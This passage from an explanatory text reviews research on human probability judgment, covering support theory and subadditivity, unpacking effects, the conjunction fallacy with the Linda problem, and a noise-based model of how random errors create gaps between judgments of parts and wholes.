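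In another of the 1997 experiments, listing the alternatives in the question removed about a third of the excess over 1. One group of 151 Stanford undergraduates judged the probability that a student majored in, say, economics "rather than another social science". Another 31 judged the probability of economics rather than political science, psychology or sociology. Averaged over the study's six descriptions of students, the judged probabilities added up to about 1.63 when the alternatives were packed and 1.43 when they were listed.

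The remaining two-thirds is a problem for the 1994 version of the theory. If a listed set of alternatives had the full support of its members, each major's probability would be its share of the same total support, and the probabilities would add up to 1. A total of 1.43 requires the listed set to have less support than its members have separately, which the 1997 inequality allows. The group that saw the alternatives listed was small, but its totals were above 1 for all six descriptions.

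Asking about frequencies instead of probabilities also reduces the excess. Koehler and colleagues had 170 undergraduates judge either the probability that a particular student had a given major, or the proportion of social science majors in a course who had it. For a statistics course, the judgments across majors added up to 1.87 for probabilities and 1.61 for proportions. For a French literature course, they added up to 1.57 and 1.11.

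Subadditivity can also occur when people recall their own lives. *Subadditivity in Memory for Personal Events* reports that people's estimates of how often particular things had happened to them added up to more than their estimate for the wider category, even when those things did not cover the whole category. The total would be too high even if they had estimated zero for the rest.

These findings don't show which answer is wrong when a direct question and a set of separate questions disagree. In the study of majors, the separate answers are clearly too high as a group, since the probabilities have to add up to 1. The probability that someone died of natural causes has no such fixed value, so a judge who gives the parts a higher total than the whole may have overrated the parts, underrated the whole, or both.

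### Forgotten cases and faint alternatives

Support theorists propose two reasons why unpacking an event increases its support. Unpacking may remind people of cases they had overlooked, or it may give more weight to cases they already had in mind. A problem from Rottenstreich and Tversky's 1997 paper illustrates the first reason. People judged "a not guilty verdict or a hung jury" more probable than the trial not ending in a guilty verdict. Someone who reads the packed version may think only of an acquittal and forget that a jury can fail to agree.

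Forgetting can't fully explain the effect. Participants in the study of majors knew all four possibilities, and some had the other three printed in the question. The judged probabilities still added up to well over 1.

Listing a part might also work as a hint. People may think cancer is likely because the experimenter mentioned it. To test this, Tversky and Koehler let each person's own phone number pick the question. Someone whose number ended in 3, for example, estimated what percentage of couples have exactly three children. The digit was arbitrary, so it couldn't be taken as a hint about family size, but the average percentages for the different digits still added up to more than 100.

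Koehler and colleagues tentatively suggest that people form a single vague impression of the alternatives and compare the evidence with that. For example, if a shop burglar had a key and all five suspects are employees, the key is evidence that fits each suspect equally well. Someone who judges the first suspect against "one of the others" may count the key equally for both because it fits both descriptions. If the key were the only evidence, the first suspect would get a probability of 0.5, when the answer should be 0.2. Repeating the question for each suspect would give a total of 2.5.

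When people consider several alternatives as a group, they also lose sight of details that only one of them has. If one of the other four suspects is left-handed, people asked about "one of the others" probably don't picture someone left-handed, so evidence that the burglar was left-handed may have little effect on their judgment. The same evidence matters more when the question names that suspect.

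The loss need not be the same for every alternative. Brenner and Koehler give each possibility its own weight within the packed alternative:

s(not A) = w(B, not A) s(B) + w(C, not A) s(C) + …

They illustrate this with an election between a popular incumbent and three challengers. A judge asked about the incumbent may think of reasons the incumbent could lose, such as a scandal, without considering any challenger in detail. Asked about the weakest challenger, the same judge may go through the stronger candidates one by one. A stronger challenger would then get less weight in the question about the incumbent. In four experiments, a possibility's weight depended both on the possibility itself and on which packed alternative contained it.

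### More evidence can make the total worse

In the study of majors, the total was higher for the two courses more closely related to the majors. It was 2.18 for statistics and 1.96 for Western civilization, but 1.61 for French literature and 1.42 for modern physics. A separate group of 46 students had rated how closely each course was related to each major on a scale from 0 to 10, and they rated statistics and Western civilization higher than the other two courses for all four majors.

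By the rules of probability, evidence that fits every possibility better shouldn't raise the total, because a gain for one possibility has to be a loss for another. In people's judgments, though, all the possibilities can gain at once. Koehler and colleagues call this the enhancement effect. They explain it by letting the discount depend on the support for the possibility in question:

w = 1 − b × s(A), with b greater than 0.

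The idea is that a judge who finds a lot of evidence for psychology won't look very hard at the other majors. If psychology looks weak, the judge is more likely to go through them individually. Koehler and colleagues estimated b at 0.107 from the ratings and judgments. With that value, four majors with a support of 2 each get judged probabilities of about 0.30 each, for a total of 1.19. If each has a support of 7, the probabilities are about 0.57 each and total 2.28. If w were constant, multiplying all the supports by the same factor would not change the probabilities.

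The straight-line formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the average judgments, but they match the totals less well. With the actual ratings, the formula gives a total of about 2.45 for statistics, where people gave 2.18, and about 1.20 for physics, where people gave 1.42. It therefore overstates the effect of the evidence.

Koehler and colleagues tested whether participants had confused the probability that a statistics student majors in psychology with the probability that a psychology major takes statistics. The second probability can be high for all four majors at once. They asked 35 other students to judge this second kind of probability. These judgments were always higher than the original ones for courses closely related to the social sciences, and always lower for the other courses. People evidently treated the two questions differently, although a few may still have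 confused them.

The effect also appeared when the researchers added evidence to a single case. Sixty people read two crime stories with four suspects each, exactly one of them guilty. They judged the probability of guilt for two of the suspects in each story, then judged it again after reading details that made most of the suspects look worse. The total across all four suspects rose from 1.67 to 1.94 in the embezzlement story and from 1.43 to 1.81 in the murder story. The one suspect who received an alibi fell from 0.37 to 0.30, so people were responding to the content of the evidence. In this study, however, the formula with a varying discount came no closer to the actual judgments than the one with a constant discount.

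In an earlier experiment by Robinson and Hastie (1985), which Koehler and colleagues review, each person judged all the suspects. The probabilities summed to about 1.5 with no incriminating clues, 2.5 with two and 4.3 with four, even though judging every suspect should make it easier to notice a total above 1. People tended to raise the probability of the suspect a clue pointed to and leave the others unchanged.

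Extra evidence doesn't always have this effect. In a 1988 study by Peterson and Pitz, people judged the probability that a baseball team's wins would fall in each of three ranges. The total rose from 1.26 with one statistic about the team to 1.86 with three, but only when the statistics conflicted, such as good batting and poor pitching. Koehler found something similar when people diagnosed fictitious patients with one of three strains of flu. The total averaged 1.28 when the symptoms suggested two or more strains and 1.07 for other patterns. So the number of possibilities the evidence makes plausible seems to matter more than the amount of evidence.

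### Physicians and lawyers

Physicians judging patients have more relevant knowledge than students guessing at strangers' majors, and more reason to be careful. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues gave physicians short descriptions of patients and asked for the probabilities of various diagnoses and outcomes. The physicians tended to give too little weight to possibilities that the question left unspecified. One case, given to physicians at Stanford, described a woman who had come to an emergency room. A doctor who underrates "something else" in such a case may become too confident in the diagnoses already on the list.

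*Forecasting Trial Outcomes* (Fox and Birke, 2002) reports six studies with experienced attorneys, using injury claims, custody disputes and antitrust cases. Three tested whether the attorneys' probabilities for two complementary outcomes added up to 1, and whether their probabilities for larger sets of outcomes added up to more than 1. Two tested whether listing an outcome's specific possibilities in the question made that outcome seem more likely. The results were consistent with support theory.

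The sixth study tested whether the wording also affected the attorneys' advice about a settlement offer. They were more inclined to advise rejecting the offer when the ways of winning were described in detail, and more inclined to advise accepting it when the ways of losing were. So the wording affected more than their probability estimates, which could have been inconsistent without changing their advice.

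Fox, Rogers and Tversky (1996) also found subadditivity among options traders, so expertise doesn't remove the effect. Testing whether expertise reduces it would require experts and non-experts to answer the same questions.

### When listing parts lowers the judgment

Under support theory, unpacking an event can't reduce its support. In 1999, Hadjichristidis, Stibel and colleagues reported a case in which unpacking seemed to do so. Students gave a lower probability to death from "asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause" than to death from "a natural cause". Tversky and Koehler had found the opposite with the same event, but they had listed heart disease and cancer, which are common causes of death and come to mind easily.

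*Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings* (Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski, 2001) tested this explanation on 162 first-year students in Britain and the United States. One question described Sarah, a cheerful eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals, and asked how likely it was that she hated some types of pets, as opposed to loving all pets. Some participants saw only this packed question. For others, the question named a typical example of a pet that a child might hate ("tarantulas or some other types of pets") or an atypical one ("horses or some other types of pets"). All three versions describe the same event, because "some other types" covers every pet not named.

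There were eight questions of this kind, one of which the researchers dropped because people's ratings of typicality went the wrong way. The average probabilities for the other seven were:

| Version of the question | Mean judged probability (%) |
|---|---|
| Packed | 56.2 |
| Typical example listed | 57.3 |
| Atypical example listed | 44.6 |
| Packed, after memorising a typical example | 55.1 |
| Packed, after memorising an atypical example | 55.0 |

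Listing an atypical example lowered the judged probability by almost 12 points, while listing a typical one made no clear difference. The drop was statistically significant whether the researchers treated the participants or the questions as the sample. The difference between typical and atypical lists was only marginally significant across the seven questions, which is a small number to generalise from.

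The last two rows show a test of whether unpacking works by reminding people of cases. Before answering, these participants spent a minute studying a list of words that included the example, supposedly for a memory test. "Horses" was therefore fresh in their minds, but it did not change their answers unless the question itself mentioned horses. At least for this kind of question, bringing a case to mind is not enough to change the judgment.

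Hadjichristidis and colleagues think that people interpret a packed category narrowly, in terms of its typical members. Someone thinking about what Sarah might hate already takes "some types of pets" to mean spiders and snakes, so mentioning tarantulas adds nothing. Mentioning horses makes them consider an unlikely case. A small result from the study of majors fits this. When students rated how closely a course was related to "the social sciences as a whole", their rating was generally closer to the rating for the most closely related major than to the average for all four. French literature, for example, was rated 3.36 for the social sciences as a whole, 3.50 for sociology, and 2.80 on average across the four majors.

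One objection is that the wording changes what people take the question to mean. Someone who reads "horses or some other types of pets" may suppose the experimenter has an unusual category in mind. Hadjichristidis and colleagues accept that interpretation is involved, but they point out that every version stated the alternative, "as opposed to loving all pets", which fixes the event being judged. However, this works only for readers who think through the logic, and the experiment shows that many don't.

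Support theory could be revised to accommodate this by assuming that people sometimes average the support for listed parts instead of adding it. In a study by Rottenstreich, Brenner and Sood (1999), participants read about Linda, an outspoken and socially conscious single woman. The participants found more support for "Linda is a journalist" than for "Linda is a journalist or a realtor", although the second statement is true whenever the first is. If "journalist" has a support of 6, "realtor" has 2 and the alternative has 6, then "journalist" has a judged probability of 0.50. Adding the supports would give "journalist or realtor" 0.57, and averaging them would give it 0.40.

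Hadjichristidis and colleagues suggest that people average when they judge by similarity, as with Linda, and add when they judge by frequencies or reasons, as with the hung jury. This would explain why the Linda result disappeared when the question was about a randomly selected American. They also mention two other repairs. One lets an unlikely part have negative support, and the other supposes that listed parts displace better examples that people would have thought of themselves.

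All of these repairs keep the formula that turns support into probability but drop the left-hand inequality, s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂), so they no longer predict in general whether listing the parts will raise or lower a judgment. Rottenstreich and Tversky, who supported the inequality, tested its prediction three times in their 1997 paper and confirmed it twice. Asking about the parts separately has given much more consistent results, with totals above 1 in study after study.

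Liu, Wang and Sun (2015) reviewed about twenty years of this research in *The unpacking effect in decision making and judgment*. They call the effect robust across cultures and fields, and also report it in judgments of how long a task will take. But they say researchers still disagree about when unpacking leads to subadditivity and when it leads to superadditivity.

### When two complements add up to less than one

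A different result casts doubt on the formula. In *A Note on Superadditive Probability Judgment*, Macchi, Osherson and Krantz (1999) asked some people how probable it was that alcohol has a lower freezing point than gasoline, and others that gasoline has a lower freezing point than alcohol. Leaving aside an exact tie, one of the two statements must be true, so the probabilities should add up to 1, but the average answers added up to less.

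No choice of support values can produce this. In support theory,

P(A, B) + P(B, A) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)) + s(B) / (s(B) + s(A)) = 1,

whatever s(A) and s(B) are. It doesn't help that different people answered the two questions. If each person's answers would have added up to 1, then the averages of two similar groups should add up to about 1 as well.

In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals both above and below 1, and they extended support theory to allow for an asymmetry between the two possibilities. A simple way to picture this is to multiply the support for the alternative by a number k. If both possibilities have equal support and k is 1.5, each is judged to have a probability of 1/(1 + 1.5) = 0.40 when the question is about it, so the total is 0.80. If k is 0.8, the total is 1.11. The original theory is the case where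 k is 1.

That special case may still be the usual one. Two complementary judgments added up to about 1 in most of the studies that Brenner and Koehler cite, and the attorneys' forecasts agreed with the theory on this point. The question about freezing points is unusual because most people know almost nothing relevant to it. Someone who can think of no reason to believe a statement may give it a low probability without noticing that they have just as little reason to believe the opposite.

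Because of such exceptions, a researcher calculating decomposition gaps has to ask the judge about both a claim and its denial. Judge A's two gaps in the bridge example, +0.16 and −0.16, were equal and opposite only because we inferred A's answer to "there is a flaw somewhere" from its answer to the denial. If A answers 0.15 when asked about a flaw directly, instead of the inferred 0.25, the gap on that claim becomes −0.26 while the other stays at +0.16.

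## Why do people rate some joint claims above their parts?

An argument joins its steps with "and", so the whole argument can't be more probable than its least probable step. In some problems, though, most people commit the conjunction fallacy by rating "A and B" as more probable than A alone or B alone.

Tversky and Kahneman (1983) studied this in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, using a longer description of Linda, the woman from the journalist-or-realtor question. Participants read that she is single, outspoken and bright, studied philosophy, cared a lot about discrimination as a student and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. They then ranked eight statements about her by probability. One was that she is a bank teller, and another was that she is both a bank teller and an active feminist. The second can't be more probable than the first, because every feminist bank teller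 is a bank teller. But 89% of undergraduates with no background in statistics ranked it higher, as did 85% of doctoral students in decision science who had taken several advanced courses in probability and statistics.

Other participants saw a list with either the joint statement or its two parts, so they couldn't compare them directly. The average ranks were about the same as for people who saw everything. Tversky and Kahneman had expected those people to notice the overlap and correct themselves, so they set about making the overlap harder to miss:

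| Linda task | Participants | Rated the joint claim higher |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the more probable of the two statements | 142 undergraduates | 85% |
| Rate each statement from 1 to 9 | 119 undergraduates | 82% |
| Same ratings, but "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 undergraduates | 57% |
| Choose which statement to bet on for an imaginary $10 | 60 undergraduates | 56% |
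| Rate each statement from 1 to 9 | 64 graduate students with several statistics courses | 36% |

Training in statistics therefore helped when the two statements appeared side by side, but not in a list of eight. Explaining the logic to untrained students did little. Tversky and Kahneman showed 58 of them the argument that all feminist bank tellers are bank tellers and the argument that Linda resembles a feminist more than a bank teller. The second argument convinced 65%.

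Knowledge of the subject didn't help either. In a study from the same paper, 103 hospital physicians ranked symptoms by how likely a patient was to have them. One patient had a blood clot in the lung after gallbladder surgery. Shortness of breath is typical of this condition and partial paralysis is very unusual, but most physicians ranked "shortness of breath and partial paralysis" above "partial paralysis". Across five such problems, an average of 91% of rankings put the combination above its less likely part. When Tversky and Kahneman asked 62 of the physicians how they had read "partial paralysis", 60 said that they had taken it to be one symptom among possible others. Their ranking would have been reasonable if they had taken it to be the only symptom.

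### When one part explains the other

In the problems about Linda and the patients, one part of the joint claim is unlikely and the other fits the evidence well. The effect depends on the description. When Tversky and Kahneman introduced Linda only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone ranked the joint statement below its parts.

The fallacy can also occur without such a description if one part explains the other. In another problem, Mr F. is picked at random from a health survey of men. Of 115 students, 58% thought he was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. In a second version, the joint claim was that Mr F. had had a heart attack and an unrelated man, Mr G., was over 55, and the rate fell to 29%. Each part was as probable as before, so the difference seems to come from the link between age and heart attacks.

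The same thing happens in forecasts. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman surveyed 115 people at a forecasting congress, most of them professional analysts. One group gave an average probability of 0.14% that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another group gave 0.47% to the Soviet Union invading Poland and the two countries suspending relations that year. Adding the invasion makes the forecast more specific, and so less probable, but it also gives a reason for the suspension. In a similar study, students gave a probability of 2.2% to a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and 3.1% to an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood.

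Adding a motive can have this effect too. Students who read about a smuggler under police investigation thought it more likely that he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police than that he had killed an employee. Tversky and Kahneman found that adding a motive tends to make a claim seem more likely if the motive is plausible but wouldn't have come to mind straight away.

### Resemblance, averaging or support from the evidence?

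Tversky and Kahneman explain the Linda problem by representativeness, meaning that people judge how probable something is by how well it matches a typical case. Linda resembles a typical feminist bank teller more than a typical bank teller. A separate group of students ranked the statements by how closely Linda resembled the typical member of each class, and their average ranks correlated at 0.98 with the average ranks for probability. For Mr F. and the forecasts, Tversky and Kahneman propose that people are similarly influenced by how strongly one event seems to cause the other.

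People might instead be averaging the probabilities of the parts when they should multiply them. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, tested a version of this idea in which the less probable part counts for more. If A is less probable than B, the judged probability is

P(A and B) = β × P(A) + (1 − β) × P(B), with β between 0.5 and 1.

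Their 29 participants watched a computer draw marbles from five coloured boxes to learn how many in each box were solid-coloured and how many were striped. They then judged the chance of drawing particular marbles from two boxes at once. If 20% of the marbles in one box are solid and 95% in the other, the chance of drawing a solid marble from both is 0.19. With β at 0.8, the value Nilsson and colleagues used, averaging gives 0.35. This breaks the rule because it is higher than 0.20, the chance of drawing a solid marble from the first box alone.

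The participants' estimates for two boxes were too high by 0.18 on average, and about half of the participants broke the rule. Seeing more draws didn't reduce the overestimation. Averaging the probabilities of the parts predicted most participants' answers better than multiplying them did, but in a second experiment, memory aids that supplied those probabilities made the estimates more accurate. Resemblance and causes can't explain these errors, because a striped marble from one box has no resemblance or causal link to a solid marble from another.

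Averaging can't be the whole explanation, however, because an average is never higher than both of the numbers that go into it. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, a student runner's best time for the mile is 4:06. Of 96 students, 48% rated the claim that he would run the second half in under 1:55 and finish in under four minutes as more probable than each of its parts. Averaging also predicts no difference between Mr F. and Mr G., since it uses only the probabilities of the parts and not any connection between them.

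A third explanation is that people report how much the evidence supports a claim instead of how probable the claim is. Crupi, Fitelson and Tentori (2008) developed this into a formal account in *Probability, confirmation, and the conjunction fallacy*. "Confirmation" here means that evidence makes a claim more probable. Suppose that 5% of all women are bank tellers and 1% are feminist bank tellers, while among women like Linda the figures are 4% and 3%. The description then lowers the probability that she is a bank teller from 0.05 to 0.04 and raises the probability that she is a feminist bank teller from 0.01 to 0.03. Someone who judges by the change will rank the joint claim higher, although it is still less probable. Crupi and colleagues prove that their account holds for several measures of support. They still regard ranking the joint claim higher as a mistake.

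This explanation could also apply to Mr F., since a heart attack is some evidence that he is over 55 but no evidence about Mr G.'s age.

Confirmation and representativeness are hard to separate. Tversky and Kahneman note that a trait can be representative of a group because it is much more common there than elsewhere. Most students they asked thought that divorcing more than four times was more representative of a Hollywood actress than voting Democratic, but most of another group thought that more actresses voted Democratic than had divorced that often.

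Confirmation and averaging are easier to tell apart. Suppose the added claim is that Linda owns a winter coat. This is very probable, but nothing in her description supports it. If people average, they should rate "Linda is a bank teller and owns a winter coat" as more probable than "Linda is a bank teller". If they go by confirmation, they shouldn't. In four studies, Tentori, Crupi and Russo (2013) varied how probable the added claim was separately from how much the evidence supported it, and the results consistently favoured confirmation.

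Some evidence conflicts with this account. Schupbach (2008), in *Is the Conjunction Fallacy tied to Probabilistic Confirmation?*, reported cases in which people committed the fallacy even though the conditions set out by Crupi and colleagues didn't hold, and cases in which all the conditions held but people tended to answer correctly. More than one process is probably involved. Support from the evidence explains the Linda problem well, but the marble results suggest that people also combine plain numbers badly.

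### Did participants answer a different question?

All these explanations assume that participants understood the question as the researchers did. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, doubt this. In everyday language "probable" can mean plausible or believable, and it isn't an error to find a feminist bank teller more believable than a bank teller. They also point out that listeners expect whatever a speaker tells them to be relevant. Participants don't need Linda's description to apply the rule for conjunctions, so when they are given one, they may reasonably conclude that the question is about something else.

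Eighteen students in Munich answered the Linda problem, and 15 of them violated the conjunction rule. The students then explained the word "probability" as if to someone who didn't speak German well. Only 7 of their 39 paraphrases were mathematical. Of the 15 students who had violated the rule, 12 gave no mathematical paraphrase, while two of the three who had followed it gave at least one. This fits the hypothesis, but the comparison group is only three people. The students also gave their paraphrases after answering, so some may have described a meaning that suited their answer.

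People also favor the less likely option in some bets. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, the experimenter rolled a die with four green faces and two red ones 20 times. Participants won $25 if the sequence they had chosen came up on successive rolls. One option was red-green-red-red-red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start. The longer sequence can't appear unless the shorter one does, so it is the worse bet, but its proportion of greens is closer to the die's. Among 125 students who played for real money, 65% chose the longer sequence. The instructions didn't mention probability, and the options weren't joined by "and".

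People can be much less likely to rate a joint claim above one of its parts when they are asked for a number of people instead of a percentage. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of the men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage both were over 55 and had had one. 65% of the students gave a higher answer to the second question. Only 25% did so when asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, and 11% when they also estimated how many of the men were over 55. Tversky and Kahneman think that counting helps people see that one group lies inside the other. Hertwig and Gigerenzer think the main reason is just that "how many" has only a mathematical meaning.

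In 1996, Kahneman and Tversky asked separate groups to estimate how many women like Linda fit a description. Even with counts, the average estimate was higher for "bank tellers and active feminists" than for "bank tellers". Hertwig objected that "and" can also add two groups together, as in "we invited friends and colleagues". In his own test in 1997, the effect disappeared when the phrase was clearer. Out of 1,000 such women, the average estimates were 132 for "bank tellers", 337 for "bank tellers and active feminists" and 125 for "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement".

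Kahneman and Hertwig then agreed to settle the matter together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) compared "and" with "and are", as in "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement". Hertwig expected "and are" to remove the effect, but Kahneman didn't. The study also used a character called James, a rebellious dropout from an artistic family, whom people could imagine as an artist more easily than as a Republican. Each participant estimated only one of the numbers being compared for each character. In two of the three experiments, participants also estimated numbers for one or more other groups, such as high school teachers.

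Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated the version without other groups on 1,032 people online, after registering their plans in advance. The average estimates out of 100 were:

| Group to estimate | 2001: one other group | 2001: no other groups | 2001: five other groups | 2021: no other groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
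| Linda: bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 | 9.9 |
| Linda: joint, with "and" | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 | 18.8 |
| Linda: joint, with "and are" | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 | 19.6 |
| James: Republicans | 28.9 | 19.8 | 12.7 | 18.4 |
| James: joint, with "and" | 33.1 | 42.7 | 22.9 | 15.2 |
| James: joint, with "and are" | 32.0 | 20.0 | 21.4 | 15.6 |

In 2001, the clearer phrase removed the effect only when people had no other groups to estimate. In that experiment, the estimate for "Republicans and artists" was almost as high as the estimate for artists alone (45.1), as one would expect if many people had added the two groups together. Hertwig accepted that ambiguity mattered less in the other two experiments. He pointed out that the extra groups had lowered the estimate for bank tellers but changed the joint estimates much less. Kahneman was surprised that the effect could vanish, and suggested that people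 read the wording more carefully when they have only one thing to judge.

The 2021 results fit neither suggestion well. Each participant again estimated only one group for Linda, but with both phrases the joint estimates were about twice the estimate for bank tellers. There was no effect for James. Chandrashekar and colleagues note that his description fits an artist less well than Linda's fits a feminist, and that people thought James was more likely to be a Republican than Linda was to be a bank teller. Both differences leave less room for the likely part to raise the joint estimate above the estimate for the unlikely part. FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the 2021 study as the only replication of the 2001 study, with a mixed outcome.

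Ambiguous words therefore explain some violations, but people still commit the fallacy when the wording is clear, when real money is at stake and when they have medical expertise. The fallacy weakens most when one person estimates counts for both parts and for the whole. The differences in the table are weaker evidence of inconsistency because they are between groups, so no participant gave both of the conflicting estimates.

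### Long conjunctions

People can overestimate a conjunction without rating it above any of its parts. Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to make people rate a conjunction above one of its parts, and they regarded this error as an extreme symptom of a more common tendency to overestimate whatever seems representative or comes easily to mind.

In *On the subjective probability of compound events*, Bar-Hillel (1973) had people choose between gambles on a single event and gambles on a series of such events. Their choices suggested that people's estimates for a series stay too close to the probability of its component events. For example, if each draw has a 0.9 chance of winning, the probability of winning seven in a row is 0.48. Someone whose estimate stays close to 0.9 will prefer this gamble to a single draw with a 0.5 chance, even though the single draw is the better bet. They can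 make this mistake without thinking that seven wins are more likely than any one of them.

People make the opposite error when one success out of many is enough. If each of seven draws has a 0.1 chance of success, the probability of at least one success is 0.52, but it seems lower because 0.1 is low. Bar-Hillel found that people underestimated the probability of such events. Tversky and Kahneman conclude that a plan that needs many likely steps to go right looks safer than it is, because it can fail in many ways that are each unlikely.

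*The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions* (Beyth-Marom, 1981) examined this exaggeration for repeated and one-off events, with and without causal links between them. The results suggest that people use different strategies in different situations, so no single formula is likely to predict the size of the error in all of them. Nilsson and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Robert Wyer, in which people's estimates for two attributes together closely followed the product of their separate estimates but were systematically higher.

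The bridge argument is more like the seven draws than like Linda. Each of its steps is fairly probable, so it has no unlikely part that a vivid detail could make more attractive. If a judge gives each step 0.9 and averages, the whole argument gets 0.9. This doesn't break the rule for conjunctions, because the argument isn't rated above any of its steps, and a researcher who checked only for that would find nothing wrong. But if the five steps are independent, the argument's probability is only 0.59. With twenty such steps it would be 0.12, while the average would still be 0.9.

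An argument can still contain a smaller version of the other problems. Suppose the debater defending the bridge expands step 2 to say that rust has eaten no more than a tenth of the steel because the council repainted the girders every five years. The longer claim is false if the council skipped a repainting, even if the rust is within that limit. But the repainting, like the smuggler's motive, gives a reason to believe the rest, so the judge may find step 2 more convincing with it.

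## How much of the gap could be noise?

A judge with coherent beliefs can still give incoherent answers by making random errors when turning those beliefs into numbers. Costello and Watts (2014), in *Surprisingly Rational*, show that such errors don't cancel out on average, and argue that these errors can explain both subadditivity and the conjunction fallacy.

In their model, people estimate a probability by counting remembered cases. Someone asked how often it rains goes through a stock of remembered days and counts the rainy ones, but has a small probability d of misreading each day, so that a rainy day counts as dry or a dry day as rainy. If it rained on a proportion P of the days, the person counts 1 − d of the rainy days and, by mistake, d of the dry ones. The average judgment is therefore

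(1 − d)P + d(1 − P) = (1 − 2d)P + d.

Symmetric mistakes pull judgments towards 0.5. With d at 0.1, a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.82, 0.1 becomes 0.18, and 0.5 stays the same. When rain is rare, there are many more dry days to misread than rainy ones, so the count of rainy days comes out too high, and when rain is common it comes out too low.

### Parts that exceed the whole

Suppose an event with probability P has n mutually exclusive parts, and the person judges each part separately. Every judgment picks up its own d, so together they average (1 − 2d)P + nd. The judgment of the whole picks up only one d and averages (1 − 2d)P + d. The parts therefore exceed the whole by

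(n − 1)d.

With four parts and d = 0.1, the excess is 0.30, even though the person has no bias towards any description and hasn't forgotten any of the possibilities. When exactly one of two possibilities is true, the two judgments add up to (1 − 2d) + 2d = 1 on average, which support theory also predicts.

Noise can't explain every total, however. If it were the only distortion, judgments of n possibilities, exactly one of which is true, would add up to 1 + (n − 2)d. The highest possible d is 0.5, where memory is no better than a coin toss, so the total for four possibilities can be at most 2. When Stanford participants judged the four possible majors of a statistics student, their average judgments totaled 2.18. Three of the four averages were above 0.5, and noise never moves an average judgment from one side of 0.5 to the other. Something else, such as the discount on packed alternatives,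 must have contributed.

### A gap made entirely of noise

Suppose a judge with d = 0.05 believes that each step of a five-step argument has a probability of 0.98, given the earlier steps. The judge's average answer about each step is 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.05, or about 0.93, and five such answers multiply to about 0.70. The judge's underlying probability for the whole argument is 0.98^5, or about 0.90, so the direct verdict averages 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.05, or about 0.86. Noise alone therefore produces a decomposition gap of about 0.16.

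The direct verdict is 0.04 too low and the recomposed verdict is 0.20 too low, so it would be a mistake to conclude from this gap that the judge is too trusting of whole arguments. The pull on each step is small, but multiplying the answers compounds it.

| d | Average answer about each step | Recomposed verdict | Direct verdict | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.16 |
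| 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.28 |
| 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.70 | 0.48 |

These figures assume that the steps are independent and that the judge's mistakes on different questions are unrelated. Under those assumptions, noise can't produce a negative gap on a conjunction, whatever the probabilities of the steps. A positive gap is therefore weak evidence that a judge favours whole arguments, unless the researcher has also estimated the noise.

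### A combination in which the noise cancels

Costello and Watts looked for combinations of judgments that would distinguish noise from other explanations. For any two events A and B,

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0,

because adding P(A) and P(B) counts the overlap twice. If people's judgments contain only noise, the two added judgments contribute two d's and the two subtracted ones remove them. The average should then be zero, however biased each judgment is by itself.

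In the first experiment, 83 people estimated how likely weather such as "cloudy", "cold", "cloudy and cold" and "cloudy or cold" was on a random day in Ireland. Across 12 pairs of events, the combination averaged 0.66 points on a scale of 100. They rated a joint event, such as "cloudy and cold", as more likely than one of its parts 49% of the time, and the combination was no further from zero for people who did so more often.

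The second experiment, with 66 students and nine pairs of weather events, added combinations in which one or two d's should remain. All of them would be zero for a coherent judge:

| Combination of judgments | Predicted from noise | Average (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| A + B − (A and B) − (A or B) | 0 | −3.9 |
| A + (B and not A) − B − (A and not B) | 0 | 3.8 |
| A + (B and not A) − (A or B) | d | 25.4 |
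| B + (A and not B) − (A or B) | d | 22.5 |
| (A and not B) + (A and B) − A | d | 26.5 |
| (B and not A) + (A and B) − B | d | 26.2 |
| (A and not B) + (B and not A) + (A and B) − (A or B) | 2d | 48.7 |
| (A and not B) + (B and not A) + 2(A and B) − A − B | 2d | 52.7 |

The pattern is striking, but the table holds less independent evidence than it seems to. The last combination is the sum of the two that averaged 26.5 and 26.2, so it had to average about 52.7. Likewise, 48.7 is the sum of 22.5 and 26.2. By the same algebra, it should also equal the sum of 25.4 and 26.5, which is 51.9, so at least one of the published averages is probably slightly off. Costello and Watts also pool the −3.9 and the 3.8 to get an average of −0.01, which looks better than either result alone.

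Cancellation doesn't rule out every rival explanation either. Costello and Watts argue that mental shortcuts would cancel only if their biases happened to match precisely, but averaging cancels for any two events if the weights for "and" and "or" mirror each other. Suppose someone gives 0.8 of the weight to the less probable event for "and", and 0.8 to the more probable event for "or". If A has a probability of 0.3 and B has 0.6, this person gives "A and B" 0.36, which breaks the conjunction rule, and "A or B" 0.54. The combination is 0.3 + 0.6 − 0.36 − 0.54 = 0.

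The combinations that leave one d are better for telling noise from averaging. For "(A and not B) + (A and B) − A", the averaging person's excess is 0.5 if both events have a probability of 0.5, and 0.26 if A has a probability of 0.9 and B has 0.5. Noise produces an excess of d in both cases. The averages in the table pool nine pairs of events, so they can't show whether the excess was the same for each pair.

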